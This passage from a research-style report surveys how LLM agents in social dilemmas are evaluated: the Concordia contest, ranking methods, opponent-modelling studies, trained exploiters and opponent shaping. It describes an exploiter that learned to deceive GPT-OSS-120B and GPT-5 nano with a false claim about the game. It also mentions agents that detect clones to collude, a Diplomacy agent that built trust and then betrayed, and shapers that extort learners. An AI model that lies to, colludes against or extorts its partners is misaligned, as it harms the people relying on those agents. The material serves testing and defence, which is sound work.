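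The agents also met only a few kinds of partner: copies of themselves, unconditional cooperators, greedy players and an untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat. Every learned partner was built on the same Qwen model as the agents. No partner was designed to lie occasionally, misread the rules, start badly and then improve, or demand slightly more than its share.

### Held-out groups in the Concordia contest

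The Concordia contest tested agents with a wider range of unfamiliar partners. It took place at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference, and Smith and colleagues published the analysis in December 2025. Concordia is a text simulation in which agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a language model called the Game Master determines what happens.

The contest had five settings. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then scored the final agents on 14 new scenarios, which had different places, times and group sizes, and background characters the teams had never seen.

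The scenarios came in two forms:

- In a **resident** scenario, most of the group are copies of the agent and a minority are background characters. It tests whether the agent's way of cooperating holds up when a few others behave differently, including selfishly.
- In a **visitor** scenario, the agent is in the minority and the background characters are the majority. It tests whether the agent can work out how the group cooperates and fit in.

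An agent could do well in one form and badly in the other. Unconditional cooperators, for example, do well in a group of their own but not when placed singly among selfish strangers. An agent can also raise its resident score by recognising copies of itself rather than by cooperating well in general. One team built clone detection into its agent, and another team's agent changed strategy depending on whether it found a colluding partner.

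Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, and the teams supplied only the program around it, which handled things like memory and prompts. Smith and colleagues rescaled each scenario's scores to run from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible). The average score was 0.426, but the average in one scenario was close to 0.9.

Only five agents did clearly better than the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these skills before the contest began, so they could not have chosen the labels to fit the results.

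Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones. Participants could submit an agent every day, see its score and study the leaders, so they may have unintentionally tuned their agents to the practice scenarios. The held-out scenarios could also have been harder. Either way, a developer who relied on the practice scores would have overestimated these agents.

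The absolute scores are now badly dated. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and some of its failures, such as losing track of its goals or producing irrelevant text, came from its general limits. Agents built on current models would probably avoid many of these mistakes, so an average of 0.426 is a poor guide to how well language models cooperate in late 2026. The contest also did not involve training the underlying model, so it is not evidence about Advantage Alignment. The contest's method is less dated, especially its use of secret scenarios and of both majority and minority roles.

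### How rankings depend on the population

The contest's main ranking used Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. Elo compares competitors two at a time and raises the rating of whichever does better. On the usual scale, a competitor rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

The leading agent was rated 1588 and the fourth-placed agent 1564. By this formula, the leader should win only 53 per cent of comparisons between them.

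The five best submissions and the rational baseline then played one another in a final round. The agent that had previously placed fourth won, and the earlier leader came last by Elo, below the baseline. The earlier leader's designers had given it several "expert" personalities, and it chose one to counter its opponents. The winner looked for common ground while taking its own expected profit into account. One small final cannot establish that the winner's approach works better among strong agents.

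The agents' rankings also depended on the method used to calculate them. Smith and colleagues recalculated the first-round ranking from the same games with four other methods, three of them borrowed from voting theory. The eventual winner ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth.

Elo has a more basic problem in social dilemmas if a "win" means outscoring one's partner. An agent that always defects never loses a prisoner's dilemma match, so it would rise in the ratings while earning very little. Average payoff avoids this problem because it counts only the points an agent earns. But the average depends on how common each kind of partner is.

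The scores in the Split No-Comm table illustrate this. The next table shows what each kind of player would average in four populations, assuming that it meets partners at random:

| Population | Advantage Alignment | Always shares | Always grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One third of each kind** | 108.6 | 99.5 | 103.6 |
| **80% Advantage Alignment, 10% each of the others** | 109.4 | 101.7 | 91.6 |
| **80% grabbers, 10% each of the others** | 90.0 | 77.7 | 88.8 |
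| **80% sharers, 10% each of the others** | 126.4 | 119.1 | 130.3 |

The Advantage Alignment agents come first in three of the populations. When most players share unconditionally, grabbers come first because they have plenty of players to exploit.

Such a population might not last, since people would switch to agents that earn more. In replicator dynamics, a simple model of this process, a kind of agent becomes more common at each step if it earns more than the population average and rarer if it earns less. In the population that is 80 per cent sharers, the grabbers spread fastest at first. But as they and the Advantage Alignment agents displace the sharers, the grabbers run out of players to exploit, and the Advantage Alignment agents eventually take over.

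Advantage Alignment agents spread in a population otherwise made up of grabbers once they exceed about 2 per cent of it. In Trust-and-Split, the threshold is about 10 per cent. Both thresholds are rough because they are based on average scores from runs that differed a lot.

Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the six models in their CoopEval benchmark. They started with equal shares of each model, simulated 1,000 steps and scored each model against the final population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best to second-worst. It had probably done well at first by exploiting vulnerable partners, which became rarer during the simulation.

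Tewolde and colleagues also used deviation ratings, a method that Marris and colleagues proposed in 2025. It treats the choice of model as a game between users. It finds an equilibrium of that game and ranks each model by how much a user would gain or lose by switching to it. Adding more copies of a model to the test leaves the ratings unchanged, whereas it would change a simple average. The table compares the three measures for the games with contracts. Payoffs are on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, and a lower rank is better:

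| Model | Average payoff | Payoff after replicator dynamics | Average rank by deviation ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning** | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning** | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Claude earns a lower average payoff than Qwen but does better on the other two measures. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too generous with contracts, and that this weakness usually mattered less once occasional defectors such as Qwen and GPT-4o became rarer.

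Average payoff is still useful alongside the simulation. The simulation assumes that users can see which agents earn more and will switch to them, which may take years or never happen. Each combination of models also played only three times per game, and a small error in the scores can build up over 1,000 steps. An agent that has to work next month will meet the partners in use then, so a realistic average is more useful for judging it than the end point of a simulated evolution.

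The safest course is to publish the whole cross-play table. Readers can then weight the partners as they see fit, and a developer can check whether an agent still outscores the others under several plausible mixes of partners.

### Whether a good score shows understanding

An agent that understands its partner should adapt to a new partner more easily than one that has memorised a few responses. But scores alone are not enough to tell which kind an agent is.

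*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two places. The seeker gets a point if the choices match and loses one if they do not, and the hider gets the opposite. The opponents were programs that form beliefs about the other player and update them by known rules, so the researchers could compare a model's predictions with the opponent's actual beliefs and move probabilities.

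In this game, a player can choose well even when its forecast is poor. If the opponent has a 0.55 probability of hiding in the first location, a seeker that believes the probability is 0.95 makes the same choice as one that knows the correct value. Training can therefore improve scores without teaching a player to predict its opponent accurately.

One version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, scored 38.3 points per match as seeker and 33.4 as hider against win-stay, lose-shift. Against GPT-5.4, it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. Xie and colleagues had no matching scores from before the training, so they could not show how much it had helped or hurt. But testing the model only against win-stay, lose-shift would have led them to greatly overestimate it.

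Xie and colleagues also took 54 decisions from recorded games and gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs. It then chose the best action 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent when it relied on its own estimate of them. In a larger test, its estimates were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. GPT-5.4 could use correct information about its opponent but had trouble working it out from the game.

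Bargaining experiments revealed the opposite weakness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each deal from 0, no better for a party than walking away, to 1, the party's ideal outcome.

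When only the seller had this list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but then tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for anything in return. Final prices depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then required both agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. Deals did not become more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

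Trust seems to work in a similar way. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects that each needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each project, the others rated how much they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next project.

The agents identified the saboteur within a few projects, but this did not significantly increase the number of agreements, so an agent may recognise a bad partner and still not act on that knowledge. The agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the instructions explained how to use the ratings.

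The number of agreements is also a poor measure by itself. In the baseline runs without trust ratings, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of negotiations, but in 68 per cent of those agreements a party accepted less than it would have got by walking away. With reasoning, this happened in 15 per cent of agreements.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked inside three open models for what the models had learned about an opponent. The models played repeated games in which each player chose between two moves, and their opponents chose with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it moved.

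The probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. Choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models' actual play in about 95 per cent of games. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not use well.

Two facts limit what can be concluded from this figure. First, a simple estimate from the moves listed in the prompt did almost as well as the probe, so the models may just have failed to use an obvious count. Second, the prompt warned that players might adapt, so a model that gave up points to try to influence its opponent would have looked irrational only because these opponents could not be influenced.

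Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' internal estimates became less consistent with the evidence as the game went on. By round ten, their updates matched the mathematically correct ones less than half as well as they had at the start. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from a model's internal activity, and the middle ones were the hardest. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again towards the end. Piche and colleagues' agents play ten-round games, so a partner that follows this pattern would be a sensible addition to their tests.

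Of these four studies, only the hide-and-seek experiments trained any of the players, and none used agents trained for reciprocity. They still suggest a way to diagnose why an agent fails with a new partner. The tester can first ask the agent to predict the partner's next move, then give it the correct answer and see whether it plays better. If it does, the agent has trouble predicting its partner; otherwise, it has trouble using what it knows. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the tester could tell the agent whether its partner's message was true.

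### A minimum set of tests

No single test covers all of these weaknesses. For a two-player game such as Trust-and-Split, a reasonable minimum would include the following:

| Test | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of the agent** | Whether the agent can cooperate at all | Conventions that only its copies understand, and a failure to retaliate |
| **Agents from other training runs, in every pairing** | Whether cooperation survives without a shared history | Habits that come from the same base model or training method |
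| **Scripted or instructed partners, including ones that start badly or defect only in the middle** | How the agent responds to a known pattern of play | Surprises that nobody thought to script |
| **Agents built on other models** | Whether the agent copes with different wording and habits | Future models, and rare but harmful partners |
| **New payoffs, labels and wording with familiar partners** | Whether the agent learned the game or memorised the prompt | Problems caused by new partners |
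| **Predictions of the partner's next move** | Whether the agent can read its partner | Whether it acts on what it knows |

For each pairing, testers should publish both players' scores for every training run. They should also keep some partners and game versions secret until the agent is final, because repeated testing against a known set can lead to overfitting. Smith and colleagues suspected such overfitting in the Concordia contest.

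Partners should differ in how they react to greed, and not only in manner, as the hostile sellers in the price-bargaining study mostly did.

The prediction test needs separate games, because asking a model to predict its partner's move can change how it plays. Agents meant to deal with people also need testing with people. Those games are slower and more expensive, so testers will usually have too few to detect rare failures.

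Testers should add resident and visitor scenarios for agents that act in groups, because two-player tests cannot show whether an agent's retaliation harms the wrong players.

None of these partners targets the agent's particular weaknesses, so an agent could pass every test and still lose badly to an opponent that had practised against it for thousands of games.

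## Testing against opponents trained to exploit the agent

To test whether an agent can be exploited, a tester can freeze the agent's weights and train a second agent, called an exploiter, whose only reward is its own score against the frozen agent. During training, the tester plots each player's average reward. If the exploiter's reward rises while the frozen agent's falls, the exploiter has found a weakness.

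In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) developed this method for zero-sum games. Once one player is frozen, the other faces a stable environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning works. They also showed that testing an agent against strong opponents can understate how exploitable it is. In a small poker game, a nearly optimal program beat a weak agent by 0.72 points a game, while an exploiter trained against that agent beat it by an average of 2.23.

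### Why the tester needs both rewards

In a social dilemma, unlike a zero-sum game, the exploiter's reward alone can be very misleading. The table shows what a perfect exploiter would earn in Trust-and-Split against four kinds of frozen agent, in average points per round:

| Frozen agent | Exploiter's best play | Exploiter | Frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares, and believes any claim about who has the winning hand** | Always claim to have won and ask for all ten coins | 55 | 0 |
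| **Shares, but always knows who has won** | Ask for all ten coins | 52.5 | 25 |
| **Reciprocates reliably** | Share, at least until the last round | About 50 | About 50 |
| **Always asks for all ten coins** | Ask for all ten coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The damage from exploitation appears almost entirely in the frozen agent's reward. The exploiter earns only 5 points more from the most gullible agent than from the reciprocating one, but the gullible agent loses all its reward.

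As the last row shows, an agent that always grabs would also pass a test that only checks whether the exploiter gets ahead. The test shows that an agent is both robust and cooperative only if the exploiter ends up cooperating, with both rewards close to 50.

### Why the result is only a lower limit

An exploiter's score is a lower limit on what the best possible opponent could earn. Any weakness the exploiter finds is real, but if it finds none, a better exploiter still might. The result depends on the exploiter's underlying model, how long it trains and how it plays at the start. Its initial play matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, so an exploiter that never lies cannot learn that lying would raise its score.

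Timbers and colleagues measured how much of the possible winnings exploiters miss. In two games small enough to calculate the maximum exactly, neural network exploiters won 86 to 97 per cent of it. In a much larger version of poker, their exploiter won 99 per cent of the maximum against a player that moved at random, but only 69 per cent against a player that always called. Always calling is one of the simplest strategies in poker, so an exploiter can miss a lot even against a very weak opponent.

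An older, hand-written method called local best response had the opposite problem. It found 99 per cent against the caller but only 65 per cent against the random player. As *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains, this method looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody will raise afterwards, which is how a caller plays. Testers should therefore use several kinds of exploiter and report the most successful one, because an average understates what an opponent can do.

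Plans that unfold over many rounds are probably the easiest for an exploiter to miss. *AI Finds A Way* recounts a game of Diplomacy without messages, in which players had to signal their intentions through their moves. Meta's agent Diplodocus repeatedly supported an expert player's units until he left himself slightly exposed, and then attacked him. An exploiter in a ten-round game could build trust similarly, but it would have to discover most of the plan by chance before earning anything from it.

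The amount of training an exploiter needs also indicates how hard the agent is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess player that always resigns with a strong player that loses to a single clever line of play. Both are fully exploitable in theory, but an exploiter would take much longer to learn to beat the strong player.

### Three tests in Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against two of OpenAI's models and against their own Advantage Alignment agents. They started each exploiter from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with multi-agent GRPO.

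| Frozen agent | Exploiters trained | Result | Time per exploiter on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 3 | Exploitation began after about 50 training steps | 56 hours |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 1 | Exploitation began after about 150 training steps | 56 hours, plus about $300 in API fees |
| **Advantage Alignment agents** | 8 | The learner ended up cooperating | 12 hours |

The exploiter did badly at first against GPT-OSS-120B, but once it gained an advantage, its lead kept growing. The same happened with GPT-5 nano. If the researchers had stopped that run after 100 steps, they would have concluded that GPT-5 nano was safe from this exploiter. The result comes from a single run, so it does not show that GPT-5 nano is generally harder to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B.

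The same false claim deceived both models. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B has rock and the exploiter has scissors, and both players know this. The exploiter says that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. If GPT-OSS-120B accepts this and asks for none, the exploiter gets 10 points instead of 0, and GPT-OSS-120B gets 0 instead of 100.

Anyone who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors can see at once that the claim is false, whereas a victim cannot check a lie about the opponent's hand until the end of the round. In the published example, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning consists of arithmetic and does not address the possibility that its partner is deceiving it.

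Both of OpenAI's models ran at low reasoning effort, which probably made this kind of mistake more likely. Piche and colleagues did not test them at higher settings. Both models are also from 2025, and current models might well notice such an obvious falsehood. The experiment still shows that a small model can learn to exploit a much larger one. An attacker could repeat the GPT-5 nano run on one GPU in a little over two days for a few hundred dollars.

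### How strong the Advantage Alignment result is

The exploiters trained against the Advantage Alignment agents failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. This fits the cross-play results, in which grabbing all the coins earned less against these agents than cooperating did, so an exploiter would need a subtler strategy.

The comparison with OpenAI's two models is not entirely fair, because the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on this game and OpenAI's models had not. But practice alone does not explain the difference, because the agents trained on both players' total points had also practised the game, and greedy partners still exploited them easily. A stronger comparison would include GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, and with a prompt warning it to check its partner's claims.

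A better exploiter might do more damage. All eight exploiters started from the same Qwen model as the agents they faced and used the same learning algorithm, so they may have shared some blind spots. Another exploiter could start from an agent that already plays greedily, or from a larger model that is better at inventing plausible lies.

The small rewards for exploitation in Trust-and-Split also make weaknesses hard to find. Suppose a learner cooperates with a perfect reciprocator for nine rounds and lies in the tenth, when its partner can no longer retaliate. The lie gains it 10 points if it has the losing hand, which happens half the time, so the average gain over ten rounds is only 0.5 points a round. A learner could easily miss a gain this small, and a tester could easily overlook it on a graph of average rewards. Exploitation can still be learned, since the exploiters of OpenAI's models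 learned to lie under the same weak incentive. But the test would be more demanding in a game where exploitation earns larger rewards.

If the exploiters faced the agents from all eight training runs, two of the exploiters met a greedy agent and had nothing to gain by cooperating. Separate results for each agent would therefore be more useful than the average.

A developer can make these tests stricter by giving the exploiter information that an outsider would lack. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that could look up the frozen agent's move probabilities while it planned. A developer has the agent's weights, so it could provide the same information. An agent that withstands such an exploiter should be safer against outsiders who see only its moves and messages.

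### Predicting current models

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran a simpler test on six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test measured how much an opponent could gain by predicting a model's choice in a single round of matching pennies. In this game, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so a predictable player loses.

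In one version, the matching player could win eight times the basic prize by choosing Top when the opponent chose Left. The only safe strategy is still to choose Top half the time, even though the larger prize makes it tempting. The six models, reasoning without a source of random numbers, chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. An opponent who always chose Right against them would have earned about 30 per cent more than in equilibrium. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the right probabilities but then settled on one action instead of randomising.

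Foster then let the models request random numbers and estimated how much an opponent could still gain. He used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best fixed action and the other half to measure how well it did, because using the same replies for both would have counted chance patterns as weaknesses. The opponent gained about 4 to 14 per cent against four of the models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the random numbers most of the time, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

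These figures are weak evidence of how the models would do in Trust-and-Split. Predictability is dangerous when players have opposed interests, but it helps a reciprocating agent, because its partner has to learn that cooperation is rewarded. Tit-for-tat is completely predictable and still hard to exploit. Foster's opponent also chose one action from a record of past replies, whereas a trained exploiter can plan over several rounds and use messages.

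His study does raise a problem that applies to any popular model. Many users may give the same model similar instructions, so an opponent that learns to beat one user's agent may also beat other users' agents. Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against two different models, and both exploiters used the same false claim, which suggests that some weaknesses may carry over between models. A tester could check this with little effort by pairing each trained exploiter with the other model.

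### When the agent is still learning

In all these tests, the agent under attack could not change. But if an owner keeps training an agent on its recent games, an opponent can try to influence what the agent learns. In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues studied this kind of attack with ShapeLLM, an opponent-shaping method for language models.

Two copies of the small model gemma-2-2b-it play each other, one as an ordinary learner and the other as the shaper. Each trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updates its weights after each episode to earn more points. The shaper updates its weights only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. It can therefore learn to give up points in an early episode if this changes how its opponent plays later.

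Both players see the moves from the previous round. The shaper also sees how often each combination of moves has occurred since the trial began. These counts show how the opponent's behaviour is changing, even though the shaper never sees the opponent's weights.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average points per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
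|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the shaper earned almost the maximum. The two averages imply that its opponent cooperated in over 99 per cent of rounds, while the shaper nearly always defected. The opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always defecting. *AI Finds A Way* reports that a related method, M-FOS, discovered extortion by itself, but even extortion leaves a cooperating victim with more than 1 point a round.

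To reach this result, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. By then the opponent had probably almost stopped defecting, so it had few chances to learn that defecting would earn more. The shaper did equally well against opponents that started by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

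Shaping can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 points if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hare because hunting stag is risky. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt stag. The shaper was still maximising its own points, but in this game the best result for one player is also the best for the other.

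Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper succeeded just because it had more information, by giving an ordinary learner a count of the moves made so far in each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still got 1 point a round. In Chicken, the informed learner did better with one set of labels for the moves, but when the researchers changed its opponent's labels, it always got the worse outcome. Its earlier success had come from how the two models happened to play at the start.

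This control does not fully separate the effect of information from the effect of the training goal, because the learner's counts restarted with every episode while the shaper's continued through the whole trial. A stricter control would give an ordinary learner counts that continue through the whole trial but still reward it one episode at a time.

The experiments used only one small model and single-token answers. Conversation might make shaping easier, because the shaper could explain what it would reward, or harder, because the opponent could recognise the attempt. A larger model might be better at shaping, resisting it, or both.

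### Measuring whether a learning process can be exploited

Lee and colleagues trained exploiters against their learning rule, DUOS, while it kept updating the agent's strategy between matches. The exploiter sees the agent's current strategy before each match and chooses its own to earn as much as possible over 100 matches. It can therefore exploit both how the agent plays and how the agent learns.

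The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no single game value, so the researchers used what tit-for-tat earns against the same rule as a baseline. An exploiter that earns no more than this has found nothing better than ordinary reciprocity. Against DUOS, the exploiter earned only 0.078 points a round more than tit-for-tat. DUOS was itself good at exploiting ordinary learners, so a rule that is hard to exploit can still exploit others.

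In matching pennies, adding exploiters to DUOS's training reduced its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 and helped in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, which could easily have been due to chance.

Making an agent as hard as possible to exploit can also lower its score. Lee and colleagues tried two versions of their rule in Chicken, where two players who refuse to yield both get nothing. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma rarely yielded, and its exploitability was 0.02. The version trained on Chicken yielded to aggressive opponents, which raised its exploitability to 0.885, but it averaged 2.11 points a round in the tournament, compared with 1.81 for the stubborn version. Against the aggressive M-FOS, yielding earned 0.98 points a round, compared with 0.11 for refusing to yield.

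### Frozen and learning agents need different tests

A frozen agent resists exploitation if no opponent can take advantage of how it reacts within a game. A learning agent must also prevent opponents from profiting by changing how it plays in future games. The Advantage Alignment agents have passed only the first of these tests, and their owners could undo that protection by continuing to train them after deployment. Outside partners would rarely reveal their rewards, so the owners would probably have to train the agent on its own rewards alone. That would make it the kind of ordinary learner that ShapeLLM exploits.

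Testing a learning agent against frozen opponents does not solve this problem. By the end of its matches with an ordinary learner, DUOS was earning 4.39 points a round. When Lee and colleagues fixed its final strategy from the first match onward, it earned 1.37 points a round in the last match, because the learner rarely cooperated. A tester who used this saved strategy as a held-out partner would underestimate how dangerous the original was.

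Weis and colleagues showed that an agent with fixed weights can still adapt within a game, and that a trained opponent can use this to extort it. The same could happen across games if the agent keeps notes on past deals or reads its old conversations. Testers should therefore have an exploiter play a series of games against the agent, letting the agent keep whatever memory it would have when deployed.

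The simplest precaution is to stop training an agent once it starts dealing with outsiders, and to run new exploiter tests before releasing an updated version. If the agent has to keep learning, its owner can at least compare its score with the score it could guarantee by playing greedily, which is 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma. ShapeLLM's victim earned 0.10 and the ordinary learner that faced DUOS earned 0.90, so this check would have caught both cases. It would not catch an extortioner that leaves its victim with slightly more than the guaranteed amount.

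## Recognising failed training runs

Some training runs fail before they produce an agent worth testing. In each dividing game, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs by Piche and colleagues ended in greedy play, and all three runs failed when they switched to another model. Different failures leave different signs, which help a developer to find the cause:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
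|---|---|---|
| **Greedy play in a few runs** | Chance differences between random seeds | More seeds, with separate results for each |
| **Greedy play in nearly every run** | Alignment weight too small | A larger weight |
| **Both players' points fall while the alignment term grows** | Alignment weight too large | A smaller weight |
| **Malformed answers, repeated retries and slower games** | The programs that generate text and update the model disagree about probabilities | Stronger corrections or a lower learning rate |
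| **Entropy rises sharply** | Settings that do not suit the model | Separate tuning for each model |
| **Messages no longer depend on the situation** | Rewards that barely differ between games | Training on games with more varied rewards |

The remedies in the last three rows come mostly from research on mathematics and tool use, so they may work less well in social dilemmas.

### Greedy runs hidden by the average

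In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight runs learned to share, while two settled at about 27.5 points a round, the score of two greedy players. The average of 41.6 hides this split. If two runs scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged

(8 × 41.6 − 2 × 27.5) ÷ 6 ≈ 46.3.

This figure is an inference, but the reported standard deviation supports it. Six scores of 46.3 and two of 27.5 have a standard deviation of 8.1 or 8.7, depending on the formula, and Piche and colleagues report 8.5. Probably no run scored close to the average of 41.6. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation puts the successful runs' average at 118.9 points instead of 109.8. On these estimates, the successful agents achieved over four fifths of the possible gain from cooperation in both games, rather than the three fifths that the overall averages imply, and the failed agents achieved almost none.

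Researchers should publish the score of every run, because a developer will use one agent rather than an average of eight. The developer can test agents in self-play and discard the greedy ones. If one run in four fails, the expected time to train a good Trust-and-Split agent rises from 48 to 64 hours on one GPU.

Eight runs are too few to measure the failure rate well, since two failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. The experiments that removed parts of the method used only three runs per version. If one run in four fails, all three will succeed 42 per cent of the time. The Trust-and-Split runs without the buffer had very similar scores, but this may have been luck.

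Chance also affects results in other kinds of fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model varied more between three seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. The share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Confirming the largest effect would have taken about 11 seeds per version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a single seed can never show that a training method is stable, though it is sometimes enough to measure a quantity that varies little within a run.

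### An alignment weight that is too small or too large

If nearly every run ends in greedy play, the alignment weight β is probably too small. If β is too large, training can reward agents for doing badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive alignment term. Suppose both players have an advantage of −1 in three successive rounds and the discount factor is 0.9. The credit for the agent's action in the third round is

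−1 + β × 0.9 × (−1) × (−0.81 − 0.9) ≈ −1 + 1.54β.

The table compares this with three rounds in which both players have an advantage of +1:

| β | Credit after three bad rounds | Credit after three good rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | −0.23 | 1.77 |
| **1** | 0.54 | 2.54 |
| **2** | 2.08 | 4.08 |

The alignment term is the same in both columns, so it does not distinguish shared success from shared failure. Only the agent's ordinary advantage distinguishes them, and its relative weight falls as β grows. With a large β, training can therefore reinforce play that hurts both players.

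To recognise a failed run, a developer should plot both players' actual points next to the alignment term. The average advantage doesn't help, because each advantage compares one game with the others in its group, so the average is always zero, however badly everyone plays.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Piche and colleagues found that their poorly performing runs eventually developed a technical problem as well. Most systems for training language models use one program to generate text quickly and another to update the weights. Both programs load the same model, so they should give each token the same probability, but they do their calculations in different orders, and rounding then produces small differences that can build up. For example, if a computer rounded every result to a whole number, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 1,000, but adding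 the two small numbers first would give 1,001.

Because of the resulting differences in probability, the training program adjusts a slightly different model from the one that played the games. Most of these differences are tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025; also presented as *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*) found some tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

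*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the damage from this mismatch by building a generating program that exactly matches the training program. With a standard generating program, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved at mathematics until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching program, the reward reached 0.753. In a smaller test, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update when the programs differed, and none did when they matched.

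Piche and colleagues report that in the social dilemmas, the mismatch led to poor updates, and the agents' language then drifted. The agents often stopped following the required format, so the program had to ask again and the games took longer. All runs had the same amount of time, so the failing ones received fewer updates. A developer should therefore compare runs by number of updates as well as by hours.

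It is unclear whether the mismatch caused the greedy play. Multi-agent GRPO produces greedy agents in every run, so greed does not need a technical explanation. The mismatch may have appeared only after these runs had already gone wrong.

### The truncated correction and its limits

The usual remedy is truncated importance sampling, which is the factor ρ in the training formula for Advantage Alignment. It weights each token by the training program's probability for it divided by the generating program's, up to a cap of 2. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the training program gives it 0.3, the token is too rare in the training data, and a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 makes up for this. If the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.2, the token would need a weight of 20, but the cap limits it to 2. The cap makes training steadier but leaves some of the error uncorrected.

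Some of Piche and colleagues' runs failed even though they used this correction throughout. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that most corrections of this kind only delayed the collapse of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics. Only the version that weights each token separately, which Piche and colleagues also use, prevented the collapse.

They also found that the mismatch grows during training, and that cutting the learning rate to a tenth suppressed it. The model's answers roughly tripled in length around step 100, which was an early warning of the collapse about 200 steps later. Their remedy is to start halving the learning rate after such a surge. Answer length can't give this warning in the prisoner's dilemma, where every valid answer is a single letter, but it is easy to track in Trust-and-Split.

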